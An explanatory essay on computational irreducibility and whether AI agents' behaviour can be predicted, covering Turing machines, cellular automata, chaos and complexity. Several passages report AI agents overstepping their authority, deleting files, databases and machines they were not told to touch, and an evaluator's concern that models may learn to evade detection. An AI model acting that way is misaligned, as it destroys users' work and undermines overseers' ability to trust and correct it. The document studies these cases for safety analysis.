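# Computational irreducibility and whether the behaviour of advanced AI can be predicted in advance

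## Programs, predictions and what an AI system computes

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after n steps with much less work than carrying out the steps. The physicist Stephen Wolfram named the property in the 1980s. People now often cite it as a reason nobody can know what an advanced AI system will do until it does it. How true this is depends a good deal on what one wants to know about the system.

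Suppose a company tells an AI agent to tidy its shared files: remove duplicates, archive finished projects, leave the rest alone. (An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands on a computer as well as write text.) Before starting it, whoever is responsible for those files might ask:

1. Which exact commands will it issue?
2. How often do agents like this one, on jobs like this one, delete something they should not?
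3. Is there any input at all on which it would delete a backup?
4. Will it finish the job?

Worries about unpredictable AI behaviour have a basis. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that the law professor William Baude asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of his lecture notes (*Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). Baude recovered the files through Dropbox.

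### Four kinds of question

M(x) is what the agent does on input x, which includes both the instruction and the files the agent finds. B is the set of things the agent should never do.

Question 1 calls for an exact prediction of M(x) itself, command by command. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model family, illustrates how demanding this is. A user inside the company had authorised the model to delete three remote machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. It could not find those names where it looked, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running on them and force-removed working copies of code. A careful observer might have guessed that missing names would cause trouble, but an exact prediction would also have had to specify machines 5, 6 and 7, which is much harder.

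Question 2 asks for a rate forecast, an estimate of the probability that M(x) falls in B when x comes from some distribution of cases. A forecaster can be wrong about every individual case and still get the rate right. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made such forecasts for OpenAI's chat models and mostly came within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. A rate also applies only to the distribution it describes. In the workplace tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases when it had no instructions about asking for confirmation, but OpenAI had deliberately filled those tests with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, so the 2.9% should not be taken as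 the rate in an ordinary office.

Question 3 is whether M(x) is guaranteed to lie outside B for every input x, including inputs that no one has thought of. Such a guarantee would mean that the rate is zero, but a measured rate of zero does not prove it. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0% for destructive actions in the same tests. The model also never failed in some other tests, and OpenAI cautions that such a result does not establish how it would behave in other settings.

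Question 4 asks for a prediction of outcome: whether M(x) has a broad property, here "job done", for this particular x. Many different sequences of commands would count as success, so the forecaster doesn't need to predict which one will occur. This differs from forecasting a success rate, because an average can hide what the user needs to know about a particular case. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, each with the same average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as roads get more winding and another as fog thickens, so a passenger who knows the route and the weather can predict fairly well how the trip will go. Two others show no simple pattern, so the passenger has little to go on besides the average. The paper argues that for systems valued for their originality, it makes more sense to predict success or safety than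 the full trace of behaviour.

Completing a task is also different from avoiding damage. On 112 routine file tasks, agents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) succeeded 99% of the time. OpenAI ran a harder test, in which it planted user changes among the files for the agent to preserve. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for leaving those changes intact, but only 0.44 for both leaving them intact and completing the task correctly.

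### Programs, steps and running time

A program is a finite list of instructions, and a step is the execution of one of them. A deterministic program does the same thing every time it starts from the same input. To reason about all programs at once, computer scientists use an idealised device called the Turing machine. It has a tape divided into cells, a head positioned over one cell, and an internal state. Each cell holds one symbol from a finite alphabet, and the number of possible states is also finite. At each step the head reads the symbol in its cell. A fixed table then determines, from that symbol and the current state, what the head writes, which way it moves and the next state. If the machine reaches its halting state, the tape holds the result, but some machines never halt.

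According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly everyone in the field accepts, whatever a reasonable general-purpose computer can compute, some Turing machine can compute too. Turing machines are therefore relevant to modern AI, despite their simplicity.

The table of a Turing machine is a finite piece of text, so one machine can take another's table as input. A universal machine U can imitate every machine this way. Given the number i of a machine and an input m, it produces what machine i produces on m, or U(i, m) = Tᵢ(m). A predictor who has the program and the input can therefore fall back on running them, and will get the answer if the program halts. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) explain in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that a universal machine with several tapes needs more steps than the machine it imitates by only a logarithmic factor, about 20 for a run of a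 million steps.

Predicting a computation, in the interesting sense, means finding the result faster than the machine itself does, as Zwirn and Delahaye put it. Determinism guarantees that there is one right answer but doesn't help anyone find it sooner.

"Faster" needs a measure that does not change with each new chip. The usual one counts steps as a function f(n) of the input size n and keeps only how the count grows. Formally, f(n) = O(g(n)) if there are constants c and n₀ such that |f(n)| ≤ c|g(n)| for all n > n₀. A program that takes 3n² + 5n + 200 steps therefore runs in O(n²): take c = 4 and n₀ = 16. The notation throws away constant factors, which can matter a great deal in practice, but for large inputs the type of growth swamps them:

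| Input size n | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 20 | 400 | about 1 million | 1 millisecond |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

The number of steps a task takes also depends somewhat on the type of machine. To check whether a string of n letters reads the same backwards, a one-tape machine has to move back and forth between the ends, comparing the first letter with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on, which takes O(n²) steps. A two-tape machine can copy the string and then read one copy forwards and the other backwards, which takes O(n) steps. Zwirn and Delahaye cite a theorem that anything a machine with any number of tapes does in f(n) steps, some one-tape machine can do in O(f(n)²) steps. Adding tapes therefore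 cannot reduce a task that needs 2ⁿ steps on one tape to n² steps.

Because of that robustness, theorists mainly distinguish polynomial time (n, n², n³ and so on) from running times that grow faster than every polynomial. People often take the related term "NP-hard" to mean more than it does. Say the company wants its archive on as few backup disks as possible. It is easy to check that a proposed split fits on five disks, but it may be hard to find one. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time check can confirm a proposed solution, and a problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. The disk problem is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time method. If they are right, no polynomial-time method packs the disks optimally in every case.

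This hardness result concerns the worst case. It doesn't establish how hard it is to pack this company's files, and for a few dozen files an exact answer may take almost no time to find. Good approximate answers can also be easy to compute. Placing the files from largest to smallest, each on the first disk with enough space, never needs more than about 22% more disks than the optimum, plus one. Anyone who argues from an NP-hardness proof that a particular AI system is unpredictable still has to show that the system's actual cases are among the hard ones and that an approximate answer would not be good enough.

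### What a language model computes

A language model is also a program, although nobody wrote most of it by hand. It consists of a fairly short piece of code and a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training and ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one forward pass, the model runs these tokens through a stack of layers, each of which uses its weights to combine numbers from the previous layer, and produces a probability for every token that could come next.

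OpenAI's Astra reportedly sends its data through some of the same layers more than once before producing each token, a design called a "looped transformer". Raschka, who writes about how such models work, notes that this adds hidden computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that the depth of the company's current models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". So a single pass is still a computation of limited depth, and long reasoning requires many passes.

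Up to this point nothing is random, apart from small rounding differences between runs on real hardware. The software around the model then draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. If the model has written "delete the folder" and gives "tmp" a probability of 0.95, "old" 0.04 and "backup" 0.001 (invented figures), about one draw in a thousand gives "backup". The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs another forward pass on the longer text. This loop repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. Many current models first use the same loop to write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that they read before giving the answer.

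The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

P(t₁, …, tₖ | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₖ | x, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁).

The chance of predicting every token correctly falls quickly as a text gets longer. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.99 at each of 500 positions, a forecaster who always names it will get the whole text right in about 0.7% of runs. More computing power would not help, because the random draws have not happened yet. Developers can remove this randomness by always choosing the most likely token or by fixing the random numbers used in the draws. The text is then determined, apart from the effects of rounding, and the remaining question is how much computation it takes to find out what the text is.

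### The agent and the world around it

An agent puts a second loop around the first. A program that engineers call a harness gives the model its instructions and a list of tools. The model writes a command, the harness executes it, and the result goes back into the text that the model reads next. With hₜ for the text so far, wₜ for the state of the outside world, aₜ for the command and oₜ for the result:

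- the model produces aₜ from hₜ;
- the world turns (wₜ, aₜ) into a new state wₜ₊₁ and a result oₜ;
- the next text hₜ₊₁ is hₜ followed by aₜ and oₜ.

The weights appear only in the first line. What a command does depends on the second, where much of the damage in real incidents happens. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Tom's Hardware reported that the backups were lost too, because the cloud provider's interface wiped them after the main database. Whether the agent would "ever delete a backup" therefore depended partly on someone else's software. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), looked into a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model had full access without protections, tried to redefine the variable that points to the user's home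 directory to make a temporary folder, and deleted the home directory by mistake.

So a forecaster who knew the model perfectly would still need to know the folders, the permissions and the provider's rules. That is feasible for a test on one machine, but when an agent reads live web pages and exchanges messages with people, wₜ includes things that nobody has a copy of.

### When one predicts, and with what access

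Before training, a developer knows roughly how much computation and data a new model will use and how many weights it will have, and can predict its average scores by extrapolating from earlier models. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* lists this among its examples of prediction. The question of which exact commands the model will issue has no answer at this stage, because the weights do not exist yet and so neither does the program that would issue them.

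Before release, developers have the model's weights but not the inputs it will receive from users. They can run the model as often as they can afford on inputs that resemble the ones they expect. Williams and colleagues had a new model write the next reply in conversations that users had held with an earlier model. This method suits forecasts of how often a behaviour will occur, but it is less reliable when the test inputs or tools differ from those in real use. For coding agents, OpenAI used another model to imitate the tools' responses. When a judging model was shown a real run and an imitation and had to pick the real one, it chose the imitation 42% of the time. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time.

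Someone predicting an AI system's next action may have nearly all the relevant information, including the weights, the conversation so far and the current files. They can also run the model, read the command it produces and then decide whether to execute it. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, a second model reviews certain commands before they run and can block them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area before they take effect. Agents noticed and undid hidden destructive side effects in 8 of 11 tasks, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. Neither method requires predicting the model's output without running it. But both cover only a short stretch of the agent's behaviour, and a staging area for files can't recall an email that has already been sent.

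A predictor's access to a system matters as much as the timing of the prediction. Some predictors can only choose inputs and read outputs. Even so, Williams and colleagues found that public collections of chats, which outsiders can use, gave informative forecasts, though weaker ones than the company's private records. Behavioural evidence is more limited when good behaviour has two possible explanations. METR (2026), an independent evaluator that examined GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote that it might become more worried if later models displayed far fewer bad tendencies, because the models might have learned to evade detection. METR held that a traditional test before release could not rule this out, and that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

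A chain of thought, where the developer shares it, gives outsiders a partial view of a model's reasoning. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that other companies would copy and extend Astra's looped design until models' reasoning became completely opaque to people.

A predictor with the model's weights can do everything an outsider can, and can also read the exact probabilities behind each token, restart a run from any point and inspect the numbers inside the network during a forward pass. Developers already inspect these numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra run with classifiers that read the model's internal activity on sensitive subjects and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it.

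## Computational irreducibility: the definition and what has been proved

A predictor that has an AI system's weights, input and files still has to work out what the system will do. Computational irreducibility is a claim about how much of that work any predictor can avoid.

### Wolfram's argument

Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, observed that one can always calculate a physical system's behaviour by simulating each step. Physicists usually look for a shortcut, such as the formula for an idealised planet's orbit, which gives the planet's position in a thousand years without calculating its positions in between. Wolfram argued that a shortcut like this requires a predictor whose computations are more sophisticated than the system's own. If the system can act as a universal computer, no such predictor exists, and the only ways to learn what it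 does are to simulate it or to watch it. He suggested that such systems are common in nature and that systems with shortcuts may be the exception.

In his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the informal wording is that predicting such a system takes almost as many steps as the system itself does. The book derives irreducibility from what Wolfram calls the principle of computational equivalence. Wolfram holds that there is essentially one highest level of computational sophistication, and that almost every process reaches it unless its behaviour is obviously simple. Wolfram's derivation then goes:

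1. To make general predictions about a system, a predictor has to outrun it.
2. To outrun it, the predictor has to perform more sophisticated computations than the system does.
3. By the principle, no predictor is more sophisticated than a system whose behaviour is not obviously simple.
4. So such systems have no general shortcut.

The third premise is a conjecture about nearly everything in the universe. It's easier to understand through a few very small systems about which mathematicians have proved results.

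### How an elementary cellular automaton runs

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells that extends forever in both directions. At each step, every cell takes a new colour that depends on its own current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have 2³ = 8 possible combinations of colours, and a rule fixes the result for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. With 1 for black and 0 for white, three of them are:

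| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The eight results, read as a binary number, give the rule its name: 00011110 is 30. Starting from a single black cell, the middle seven cells develop like this:

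| Row | Rule 30 | Rule 90 | Rule 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0001000 | 0001000 | 0001000 |
| 1 | 0011100 | 0010100 | 0011000 |
| 2 | 0110010 | 0100010 | 0111000 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1010101 | 1101000 |

For example, the centre cell of row 2 under rule 30 has 111 above it, so it turns white. The pattern is at most 2n + 1 cells wide at row n, so running a rule to row n takes about n² cell updates.

### Rule 90 has a shortcut

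Under rule 90 a cell turns black when exactly one of its two neighbours was black, which is the same as adding the two neighbours and recording only whether the sum is odd. Each number in Pascal's triangle is also the sum of the two above it. So a cell reached from the top by n diagonal moves down, k to the right and n − k to the left, is black exactly when the binomial coefficient C(n,k), the number of possible orders of those moves, is odd.

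C(1,000,000, 64) is an enormous number, but its parity is easy to find. By a theorem of the nineteenth-century mathematician Édouard Lucas, C(n,k) is odd exactly when n has a 1 in every binary place where k has one. In binary, 1,000,000 is

11110100001001000000.

The binary form of 1,000,000 has 1s in places 6, 9, 14, 16, 17, 18 and 19, counting from zero at the right. The number 64 is 2⁶, so its only 1 is in place 6, where 1,000,000 also has a 1, and the cell with k = 64 is black. The number 32 is 2⁵, and 1,000,000 has a 0 in place 5, so the cell with k = 32 is white. Running the rule to that row would have taken about a trillion updates. The same theorem gives the number of black cells in the row. Each of the seven 1s can be present in k or absent, so 2⁷ = 128 of the 2,000,001 cells are black.

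For repetitive and nested patterns, Wolfram built other cellular automata that take a cell's position as input and find its colour at step one million in 20 steps. He points out that true reducibility usually saves this much computation. Bundling several steps of the original rule into one is always possible, but it may save nothing because the bundled rule is more complicated.

However, the saving depends on what one wants to know. Row n has about n cells, so writing it all out takes at least about n steps. For a full row, the shortcut therefore reduces the number of steps from about n² to about n, rather than to something like log n.

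### Rule 30 has no known shortcut

Under rule 30, a cell's new colour depends on whether p + q + r + qr is odd or even, where p, q and r are the current colours (0 or 1) of the left, centre and right cells. Without the product qr this would be rule 150, which mathematicians can analyse completely. Rule 22 also has a product term, and *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves an exact formula for it, so a product term does not by itself prevent a shortcut. Unlike rule 22, rule 30 does not treat left and right alike, and whether it allows similar compression remains open.

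Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the column straight below the first black cell:

1. Does it always remain non-periodic?
2. Do black and white occur equally often on average?
3. Does computing its nth cell take an effort that grows at least in proportion to n?

Problem 3 is the one about irreducibility, although a negative answer to problem 1 would supply a shortcut. The first billion cells contain 500,025,038 black and 499,974,962 white ones and show no repetition. A fair coin would be expected to give a similar result, but this doesn't prove that later cells follow the same pattern.

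Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page from a personal research project, listed all three problems as open in October 2026. The most progress has been on problem 1. In 1986 Erica Jen proved that no two columns can both become periodic. Her argument uses the fact that two adjacent columns determine the column to their left, and so on for each column further left. In *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, Condrey (2026) proved that no column can settle on a single colour if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of black cells. For the centre to keep one colour forever, it would need infinitely many black cells to its left, which a finite start never produces. Columns that end up alternating between black and white are the next unsolved case.

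There are only partial results on problem 3. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) considers finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states and no other memory. It shows that a finite automaton needs at least 8,191 states to read the binary digits of n from right to left and output the nth cell of rule 30's centre column. The Thue–Morse sequence, which is the centre column of another simple rule, needs only two states, because its nth term depends only on whether n has an odd or even number of 1s in binary. The result therefore excludes shortcuts that use smaller automata of this type, but not larger ones or other kinds of program.

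Rule 30's cells are much easier to compute near the edges of the pattern. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) describes formulas for the diagonals parallel to an edge. Once the formula for a diagonal is known, the work of finding that diagonal's cell in row n grows only with log n. But the centre column crosses a new diagonal in every row, and the formulas grow quickly, in one version from 105 terms for diagonal 20 to 64,939 for diagonal 44. The paper gives no lower bound on the work needed to compute a centre cell.

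Wolfram also tried statistical tests and neural networks on the centre column and found nothing useful. Decades of failure are some evidence that there is no shortcut, but arguing that something is impossible because nobody sees how to do it has a mixed record in this area. Until the 1990s, people assumed that nobody could compute the nth digit of π without computing the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way, although the work required still grows at least in proportion to n.

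Wolfram has no doubt that computing rule 30's centre column can take less than n² effort, but he suspects that it can't take less than n. Whether rule 30 counts as irreducible could therefore depend on how large a saving must be to qualify as a shortcut.

### Rule 110 is universal

Rule 110 can carry out any computation. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, gives a procedure for translating a Turing machine and its tape into a starting row from which Rule 110 simulates the machine. The row has a central pattern, with one pattern repeating forever to its left and another repeating forever to its right.

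For some time this simulation seemed to need exponentially more steps than the original machine. In *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, Neary and Woods (2011) describe how they reduced the slowdown to polynomial. Their result implies that predicting rule 110 is P-complete, which is a statement about parallel computing.

P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. Some of these problems become much faster to solve with more processors. With enough processors, for instance, a computer can add a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs all at once, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. Such problems belong to the class NC, which contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time that grows only like a power of log n, where n is the size of the input. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every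 other problem in P has a fast parallel translation into it. A fast parallel method for a single P-complete problem would therefore give one for all of P and make P equal to NC, but most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ.

The prediction problem is to find the result of running the rule for t steps from a given starting row. The input includes t as a string of t marks, so running the rule takes time polynomial in the input's length. If P ≠ NC, no method can solve the problem for every starting row in time that grows like a power of log t, even with a polynomial amount of parallel hardware.

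This is a proven result about a very simple system, and it is a reasonable starting point for people who cite irreducibility. It is weaker than irreducibility, because it does not rule out a method that needs t^1.5 steps where direct simulation needs t². It is also a worst-case result, so it covers the starting rows that encode difficult computations and may not reveal much about others. An all-white row, for example, stays white forever under rule 110, so its behaviour is easy to predict.

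### Zwirn and Delahaye's definition

Wolfram's informal definition doesn't specify what "almost as many steps" means, or in what sense a predictor has to go through them. Zwirn and Delahaye tried to make both precise.

They reject the most literal reading, under which any program that computes row n must first produce rows 1 to n − 1, because it is too strict. A program could store each row with one cell altered and correct that cell at the end. It would never go through the automaton's own states, but it would save no work.

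They also consider defining irreducibility by the complexity of the rows. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. One might call an automaton irreducible if its rows are at least as complex as the row number n. But an automaton that just adds a black cell at each end of a black block passes that test, because the block's length records n, even though its rows are trivial to predict. Another candidate is Charles Bennett's "logical depth", roughly the time that the shortest program for a string takes to print it. But this definition allows a different program for every row, and the question is whether one program can handle all n. Both measures also fail for yes-or-no functions, because a single-bit answer is never complex or deep, however hard it is to compute.

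Their own definition compares programs. Call a program a simulator if, on the way to row n, it writes out all the earlier rows in order. Let M be an efficient simulator, meaning that no other simulator beats it by more than a constant factor, and let T(n) be the time it takes. Another program is an *approximation* of a simulator if:

- while computing row n, it writes down data r₁, r₂, and so on, in order;
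- a single fixed program P can turn each rᵢ into row i;
- the time P needs for this, F(n), is negligible compared with T(n)/n, the average time that M spends on a row.

An automaton is computationally irreducible if every program that computes all its rows is an approximation of a simulator.

From this they prove that no program can compute the rows of an irreducible automaton faster than M by more than a constant factor. Suppose some program did. It is an approximation, so one can modify it to pause each time it writes an rᵢ, use P to write out row i, and continue. Together, the pauses take a negligible share of T(n). The modified program is a simulator and is essentially as fast as the original. But M is an efficient simulator, so the original can't have been substantially faster than M.

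Taken literally, the condition on P is very strict. Simulating rule 30 takes on the order of n steps per row, and a row has 2n + 1 cells, so P does not have time to rewrite the whole row. A program that stored every row with black and white exchanged would therefore not count as an approximation, and its existence would stop rule 30 from counting as irreducible, even though the program isn't a shortcut. The theorem is still correct, but this looks like a defect in the definition. Zwirn's *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) revised the definitions to make them more robust.

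Zwirn also separates two ideas that the definition combines. The first is that nobody can get the nth result faster than by computing all the results in turn. The second is that every method has to pass through something close to the earlier results. The second implies the first, but a calculation could be slow without passing through anything close to those results. For example, computing n! seems to require about n multiplications, but one can do them in any order and need not obtain 1!, 2!, 3! and so on along the way.

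Nobody has proved that a natural example satisfies the full definition. Zwirn and Delahaye offered a list of candidates that included rule 30, rule 110, the nth prime number, n! and 2ⁿ written in base 10. Zwirn's later analysis counts against n!, and also against 2ⁿ, since squaring 2ⁿ gives 2²ⁿ directly and skips everything in between. (Rule 90 also appears among the hard automata in their classification table, but this is apparently a misprint for rule 30. The same table lists it among the automata with a shortcut.)

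The definition concerns programs that work for every n. For any one finite case, as Zwirn and Delahaye note, the fastest program is always something like "print the answer". Wolfram has published the first billion cells of rule 30's centre column, so anyone who wants the 700-millionth can look it up, although somebody had to run the rule to produce the list. In practice, finding an answer for the first time can take a great deal of computation, but formal irreducibility doesn't establish how much is needed for any single case.

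### Why a universal machine has no general shortcut

One result in this area, the time hierarchy theorem, depends on no unproved assumption. It shows that computers can solve more problems when given somewhat more time. In the version that Zwirn and Delahaye use, some problems are solvable in O(n² log² n) steps but not in O(n²).

The proof constructs such a problem using a program D, which takes another program's description as input. D runs that program on that description for a fixed number of steps and, if it gets a yes-or-no answer in that time, returns the opposite. D needs a little longer than the fixed limit because it has to keep track of the simulation. Suppose some program J always gave the same answers as D but finished within the limit. Given J's description, D would run J to the end and return the opposite of J's answer. J and D would then disagree on that input, so no such J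 can exist.

A universal machine can run every program, including those that the theorem shows can't be sped up much. A general method for getting a universal machine's results much sooner would speed up those programs too. Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that a universal machine can't be sped up by more than a factor of about log² n, or roughly 400 for a million steps, ignoring constants. Wolfram makes the same point less formally by arguing that a universal system can imitate any predictor, so a predictor that always outran the system would also have to outrun itself.

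Since rule 110 simulates Turing machines with only a polynomial slowdown, the same reasoning excludes a formula that works for all of rule 110's starting rows and is as quick as rule 90's. This is the firmly established part of Wolfram's 1985 argument. The result is about all programs or all starting rows taken together, and it leaves open which particular runs have shortcuts. It doesn't yet apply to rule 30, because nobody has proved that rule 30 is universal. Cook built a computer inside rule 110 from recognisable moving structures, but Wolfram sees no comparable structures in rule 30.

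An exhaustive search can show whether any very small predictor is faster than the computation it predicts. Wolfram searched all of the roughly four billion Turing machines with four states and two colours and found that, for certain computations, none was faster than the machines he had started with, though a larger machine might be.

### Objections to the principle of computational equivalence

Wolfram needs the principle of computational equivalence to get from these results to the claim that most complex systems are irreducible. Part of the principle is widely accepted: if the Church–Turing thesis holds for physical processes, no process can compute more than a universal computer can. Wolfram is explicit that the principle also makes a much stronger claim, that almost every process that is not obviously simple reaches this limit. The argument that irreducibility is common depends on this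 second claim, which has not been proved.

Critics complain that the principle is vague. The essay *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence* says that the book never states the principle formally, but acknowledges that the Church–Turing thesis is also stated only in words. I think the phrase "obviously simple" is a worse problem.

If someone finds a shortcut for a complicated-looking system, a defender can reply that the system was simple all along, and then no discovery could count against the principle. Wolfram describes the principle as partly a law of nature, partly an abstract fact and partly a definition, which doesn't remove the worry. He does write, however, that future work might show some aspect of it to be invalid.

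Some systems look complicated but have shortcuts. The powers of 3, written in base 6 with one per row, form an intricate pattern of digits that a cellular automaton can generate row by row. Yet repeated squaring gives 3 to the power of 1,000,000 in 25 multiplications. Wolfram acknowledges one class of reducible systems whose behaviour does not appear simple, but strongly suspects that such systems are very rare. They may be, but nobody has counted them. Zwirn cites further evidence that a system's appearance is an unreliable guide to whether it is reducible. Reisinger and colleagues took a game with reducible rules and re-expressed it in an equivalent form that seemed irreducible.

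Another objection is to the second step of the derivation, from equal sophistication to the absence of a shortcut. Universality concerns what a system can compute from a suitable start, not how long it takes to find the result of a given run, which is what irreducibility is about. Wolfram conceded in 2019 that universality doesn't determine what happens from a particular starting row or how long a particular result takes to compute. In the book, he answers that the principle covers this too, because part of the principle is that systems perform sophisticated computations from typical simple starts. Cook's proof for rule 110 doesn't support that part, since it relies on carefully designed starting rows. Wolfram agrees that even proving universality for a wide range of systems would not establish the full principle.

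Some objections come from traditional mathematical physics, where models often use continuous quantities or equations that a system must satisfy. Such models can make a natural system seem less or more sophisticated than a computer. Wolfram replies that these impressions come from the idealisation. An equation may state a constraint without giving any procedure by which a real system could find a solution, so the equation doesn't show that the system can solve it. His 1985 paper states the underlying assumption that physical systems hold a finite density of information and transmit it at a finite rate. Even if that is right, it supports only the upper limit on computation. It leaves open how many systems reach that limit, and whether a system without a shortcut to its exact state might still have predictable broad features.

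## How irreducibility differs from chaos, randomness and emergence

People who write about AI often use "irreducible", "chaotic", "random" and "emergent" as if they all meant "unpredictable". *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses "chaos" for random variation in a language model's answers, while physicists use it for systems that can be fully deterministic. The differences matter because they determine whether a predictor would be helped by a better measurement, a missing piece of data or only a faster method.

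### Chaos

A deterministic system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, while its states stay within bounds and don't settle into a cycle. If two runs start a small distance d₀ apart, their distance after t steps is roughly

d(t) ≈ d₀e^(λt)

until the gap is about as wide as the system allows. The rate λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, and Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call a positive value a defining signature of chaos.

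One of the simplest chaotic systems takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole part: x → 2x mod 1. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point. Errors double with each step, so the Lyapunov exponent λ is ln 2. If the starting number is measured to within a billionth, the forecast is worthless after 30 steps.

Yet this map has a shortcut, because its nth value is 2ⁿx₀ mod 1. If the start is a fraction p/q, we only need the remainder when 2ⁿp is divided by q, which repeated squaring finds in a few dozen multiplications for n = 1,000,000. Starting from exactly 1/7, the value after a million steps is 2/7. A program that simulates each step with standard 64-bit floating-point numbers gets this wrong, because it stores 1/7 to only 53 significant binary digits. Repeated doubling uses these up, and the program gives 0 from step 54 onwards. The formula also works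 for irrational starts such as √2 − 1, whose values never cycle as those of fractions eventually do, but it then needs more than n binary digits of the start.

Zwirn and Delahaye list another chaotic map, xₙ = 4xₙ₋₁(1 − xₙ₋₁), as a candidate for irreducibility. But its nth value is sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀), so you can calculate the first ten digits of that value without calculating the values in between.

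Irreducibility doesn't depend on uncertainty about the starting state. Each cell in a cellular automaton is either black or white, so a predictor can know rule 30's starting row exactly. If rule 30 is irreducible, the predictor still has no shortcut. The program D from the time hierarchy theorem is a proven example. Its input is a finite text, which a predictor can also know exactly, but no program gives all of D's answers within the time limit.

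Chaos limits what an advanced AI could predict about the world. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the example of pinball, where a little uncertainty about the ball prevents any intelligence from planning a shot that bounces more than a few times, although it might still be possible to predict the statistics of many shots.

It's less clear how much chaos limits predictions about the AI itself. A prompt is a finite text, so a predictor can have an exact copy of it. Jaca and colleagues made tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside a small reasoning model, which always chose its most likely next token. The changed runs typically produced the same tokens as the original at first, and the difference inside the model sometimes shrank. Once one token differed, the texts quickly separated. An exponential curve generally fitted these jumps poorly,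 so "chaos" describes them only loosely. The experiment is better evidence that an exact forecast for one prompt may not hold for a nearly identical one.

Smoother chaos appears when a model's output is fed back without choosing a token. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, repeatedly fed models a probability-weighted average of all possible next tokens. Depending on the settings, the loop repeated itself or behaved chaotically. Jones could still forecast how long runs would stay near a repeating pattern that had just vanished, and 42 of 48 forecasts were right to within one cycle. This loop differs from ordinary text generation, but it shows that people can predict some features of a system capable of chaos.

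### Algorithmic randomness and logical depth

Kolmogorov complexity also gives a precise meaning to "random". With U for a universal machine and ℓ(p) for the length of a program p, the complexity of a string s is

K(s) = min{ℓ(p) : U(p) = s}.

Changing the universal machine changes K(s) by at most a constant. A string is algorithmically random if K(s) is about as large as the string's own length, so that no description of it is much shorter than the string itself. Most strings are like this. There are 2ⁿ binary strings of length n, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 digits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits.

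The first billion cells of rule 30's centre column look like coin tosses, but a program of a few lines can print them. They are therefore very far from algorithmically random, even if there is no shortcut for computing them. By contrast, almost certainly no program much shorter than a list of a million real coin tosses can print that list, but anyone who has the list can look up toss 700,000 immediately. Someone without the list can't compute the toss, however much computing power they have, because they lack the information.

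Bennett's logical depth comes closer to irreducibility, because it measures the running time of the shortest program that produces a string, rather than the program's length. The coin tosses are shallow, because their shortest program is essentially "print this list", and a million zeros are shallow too. A deep string has a short program that takes a long time to run. Rule 30's billion cells may be an example, if no comparably short program prints them much faster than running the rule does.

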